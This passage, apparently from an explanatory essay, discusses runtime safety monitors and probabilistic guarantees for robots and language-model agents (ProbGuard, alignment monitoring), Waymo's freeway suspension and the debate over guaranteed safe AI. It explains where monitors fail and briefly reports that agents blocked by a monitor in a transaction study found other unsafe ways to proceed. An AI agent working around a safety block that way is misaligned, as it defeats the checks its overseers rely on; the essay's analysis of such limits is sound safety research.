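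The caution is guaranteed only if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. The program learns these intervals with the adaptive Bayesian method that Suilen and colleagues developed for robust MDPs. The intervals approach the true values as the data grow without limit, but the method gives no data-error probability, meaning the probability that the intervals are wrong after a finite number of runs, such as 10,000.

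The engineers must also know the states and the possible transitions. When the team hid some state variables in a snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for some sequences. Scale was another problem. With 10,760 states, all the monitors were far from the ideal one, and learning for the largest model, with 21,520 states, didn't finish within 12 hours. On a model with 2,161 states, one risk estimate took 20 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot.

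### Warning a language-model agent

An AI assistant that reads and writes ordinary language has too many states to list. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. These three facts give at most eight states, some of them impossible.

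The program then learns a Markov chain by counting transitions in recorded runs. In the example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 0.168. The program adds 1 to the count of every transition that an expert has marked as possible, so that one missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero. If four transitions are possible from this state, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%.

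The program uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from each state onwards. It intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ, for example at 0.86 when θ = 0.9. The program can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's instructions that names the rule and the risky transition. If it adds a warning, the agent decides how to respond.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of intervention on simulated household tasks:

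| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion, a much better trade-off than stopping the agent at θ = 0.3 or 0.5. But about one run in seven was still unsafe. The threshold of 0.9 determines only when the agent gets a warning, so it does not limit the risk of unsafe behaviour afterwards to 0.1.

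The team also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. For traffic rules with deadlines, such as stopping within 10 seconds when a yellow light appears, the monitor adds a countdown to the state, and the rule is broken if it runs out.

With the threshold θ set to 0.3, the monitor warns only when it estimates the probability of a violation to be above 70%. At this setting it raised no false alarms on safe drives from six other situations, and in the best of the seven scenarios its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three scenarios the average warning time was less than a second, and in one it was 0.01 seconds, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds a single check takes. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm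 rate on safe drives was 100%.

### When the agent, its users or its tools change

Given enough recorded runs, *ProbGuard* guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over those runs, that the calculated probability of staying safe is within a chosen distance of the true one. For a distance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving scenarios need 185 to 1,016 runs each and the household tasks need 530 to about 100,000 each. They recorded only 30 runs for each, so their tests show that the monitor can be useful, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

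Even with enough runs, a distance of 0.1 is large, because if the calculated value is 0.86, the true value could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, on either side of the 0.9 threshold.

Driving needs particularly precise estimates because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of the steps. Suppose that at each step a car leaves its current state for a safe one with probability 0.00001 and for an unsafe one with the same probability. The risk is then 1/2. If the probability of the unsafe exit is actually 0.00003, the risk is 3/4, so an error of 0.00002 changes the risk by 0.25. For driving, the team therefore dropped the rule of adding 1 to each count and accepted a weaker guarantee, which treats transitions missing from the data as impossible.

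The monitor's estimates assume that future runs come from the same source as the recordings, and the monitor doesn't update its chain while the agent operates. Suppose the chain gives a 0.92 probability of staying safe when the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen. The manufacturer then installs a new language model that makes the agent accept errands more readily, and the true probability falls to 0.75. The monitor still uses 0.92 and raises no alarm. More recordings of the old agent would only make the outdated figure more precise. The figure can also become outdated if users start giving the agent several tasks at once, or if a delivery app starts sending it to the front door more often.

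The choice of facts can also be wrong from the start. An agent in the kitchen is more likely to leave if somebody has just rung the doorbell, but the three facts don't include the doorbell. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such errors. An operator could deal with known changes by recording new runs after every update, but 530 or more runs per task is a lot of work, and this wouldn't catch unannounced changes in users' habits.

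Few researchers have worked on probabilistic guarantees for such agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and classed only one, *ProbGuard*, as probabilistic. The true number is somewhat higher. A later check found ten eligible studies that the search had missed, including ShieldAgent, which uses probabilities to weigh its rules. The 38 also don't include the work of Solko-Breslin and colleagues on linked tool failures.

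Dantas and colleagues also found that run-time guarantees for these agents cover only single steps or short horizons, which matters because an agent can work around a block. In one study of agents that handled transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. As a result, in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

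### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Some domain assumptions are easy to check directly. For example, the hospital robot's stopping rule assumed a top speed for people. If the robot is moving slowly, it can still stop in time when its sensors detect a running nurse 3 metres away, but not when she runs out of a doorway 1 metre away.

Probabilities are harder to check, because no single outcome contradicts a prediction of 0.90. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, developed monitors for this purpose. By alignment they mean the match between a model and the system it describes, not the values of an AI. Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state. The monitor then observes the actual state and scores the prediction. One of the scores they use is the Brier score:

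Σ (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. The lift model predicts 0.90 for success, 0.08 for no answer and 0.02 for a stranding. Its scores are

lift comes: 0.10² + 0.08² + 0.02² ≈ 0.017

no answer: 0.90² + 0.92² + 0.02² ≈ 1.657

robot stranded: 0.90² + 0.08² + 0.98² ≈ 1.777

If the model is right, the average score is 0.183. After the lift service deteriorates, it is 0.271.

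The monitor reports an interval around the average score so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true expected average at every moment of the run. This holds even if the environment changes over time or reacts to the system, so the guarantee is much more general than those that assume future cases resemble past ones. However, it applies only to the past, and because the average covers the whole record, it responds slowly to a late change.

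A score is also hard to interpret by itself, because even a perfect model can't predict random outcomes. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin has an average score of 0.5. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also built a monitor that compares the model with a reference model on the same observations.

They tested this monitor on eight Markov chains, using one model with random noise added to the probabilities and another with the probabilities inverted, so that likely transitions became unlikely. The monitor rejected the inverted models after about 30 to 80 observations. With the noisy models, most decisions took between 60 and 560 observations. Four of the 64 comparisons were still undecided after 1,000. In three of those, the reference was the true model, so for three of the eight systems the monitor had not yet distinguished a slightly wrong model from the true one.

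The lift shows why this can take so long. The old model's score rose from 0.183 to 0.271 mostly because the lift has become less predictable. A model with the correct new probabilities would still score 0.266, only 0.005 better. With δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires about 17,000 requests to establish that the new model is better, mostly because the formula allows for the widest possible range of scores. With the actual range for these two models, about 2,000 would be enough.

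Counting how often the lift strands the robot, an outcome that the hospital's guarantee depends on, is faster than measuring how well the model predicts everything. Seven strandings in 100 requests give a Clopper–Pearson interval that starts at 0.029, above the 0.02 in the model. A monitor that repeated this check after every request would need somewhat more data to keep the same error rate, but still far fewer than 2,000 requests.

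### Events that leave no trace

Henzinger and colleagues describe a monitor that gives extra weight to chosen states and transitions. In their example, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave once it enters, and the modeled probability of staying safe is 0.9. The real system can leave the group and will eventually reach an unsafe state, so the true probability is 0. The model also lacks a transition between two states inside the group, but that omission is harmless. The weighted monitor focuses on exits from the group, and it detected the mismatch earlier than the ordinary monitor did.

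In that test, the missing exit had a probability of 0.1, so it soon appeared in the data. If it had a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of seeing nothing in 1,000 steps would be

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The average score would hardly change either. A single Brier score is at most 2, so an event that happens once in 10,000 steps adds at most 0.0002 to the average.

A single observed transition that the model treats as impossible refutes the model, however good its average score. But that transition may be the accident itself, so monitors are most useful for problems that begin with small, frequent deviations, like the lift's decline. When a fire drill sends 200 people into the corridor, the robot has no such warning unless somebody tells it beforehand.

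### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly had trouble when people or roadworks created conditions they don't handle well. On November 5, 2026, three of the cars drove into a construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

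Waymo already knew about the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV says the November incidents occurred after Waymo took corrective action. The repair may have worked for the closures seen in May, but it didn't make the cars safe for every closure they would encounter.

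The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a case similar to that of the nurse who disappears from view. A car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then something briefly hid the officer, and the car was in a collision. Camera images can look the same whether an officer has left or is behind a van. A cautious monitor would have to keep treating the intersection as manually controlled until it had evidence that the officer was gone. The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished a software update for such intersections on November 6 but was still working on the one for closed lanes two weeks later.

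Waymo's crash record over the same period was very good. Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than average human drivers would have had over that distance. It reports 55 fewer of these crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Crashes in which an airbag opened were down by 82%.

These figures are strong evidence about average safety on the roads where the cars drove, but they mostly cover city streets. The human benchmark covers surface streets, not freeways, according to an earlier version of Waymo's page, and the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026).

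The figures also leave out events that cause no crash. Waymo says that the freeway construction incidents in November involved no collisions or injuries, so its crash counts would not include them. A car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone has still broken an assumption that their safety depends on. A guarantee would have to cover that situation, for example by stating that the car stays out of any lane closed with cones in a standard layout. Engineers could test such a statement and monitor its assumptions, which they can't do with a crash average. But the average includes accidents from causes that nobody thought to write into a guarantee, so regulators have good reason to ask for both guarantees and averages.

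### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want guarantees that cover much more than closed lanes and hidden police officers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers of advanced AI systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model supplies D in S, D ⊨ R, and for a powerful AI system it would have to include people.

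Critics doubt that such a model can be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He adds that the most worrying threats from AI involve processes too complex to model and measure in the detail a proof would need.

Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of robots in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, which draws on discussions at a programme of the AI conference AAAI. They consider complete verification in an open world infeasible, partly because nobody can list in advance everything that people might do. They also point out that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise. They propose combining tests and proofs about individual components with monitors and fallbacks.

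One reply is that Dalrymple and colleagues promise safety only relative to the world model, which can be cautious instead of detailed. The hospital robot's stopping rule, for example, assumes only a top speed for people, which engineers can measure and monitor.

This reply is convincing for collisions, because physics limits how fast people can move. It is much weaker for harm that depends on people's decisions. Suppose an AI system advises a hospital's managers, and the specification requires that its advice not lead them to close a ward that patients need. No known limit on human behaviour constrains their decisions the way a top walking speed constrains movement. The verifier can't approve any advice if the model includes every possible reaction by the managers. Somebody has to justify any restriction on those reactions, and there is far less data on decisions of this kind than on how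 drivers brake.

In more recent proposals, the system corrects its world model during operation. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes an agent that learns a world model, measures how reliable the model is in different places, and repeatedly checks its guarantees against the model. When the agent meets something new, a language model writes a revised world model as a formal program, and a verifier checks the program against the specification. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, not a working system, and warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent.

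The verifier can find conflicts between the program and the specification, but finding conflicts between the program and the real building requires observations. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery agent that discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the agent has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified because there is too little data. But on the first morning that forklifts are sent through the main corridor instead, the verifier can't mark the corridor as uncertified for the same reason, because the agent has used it thousands of times.
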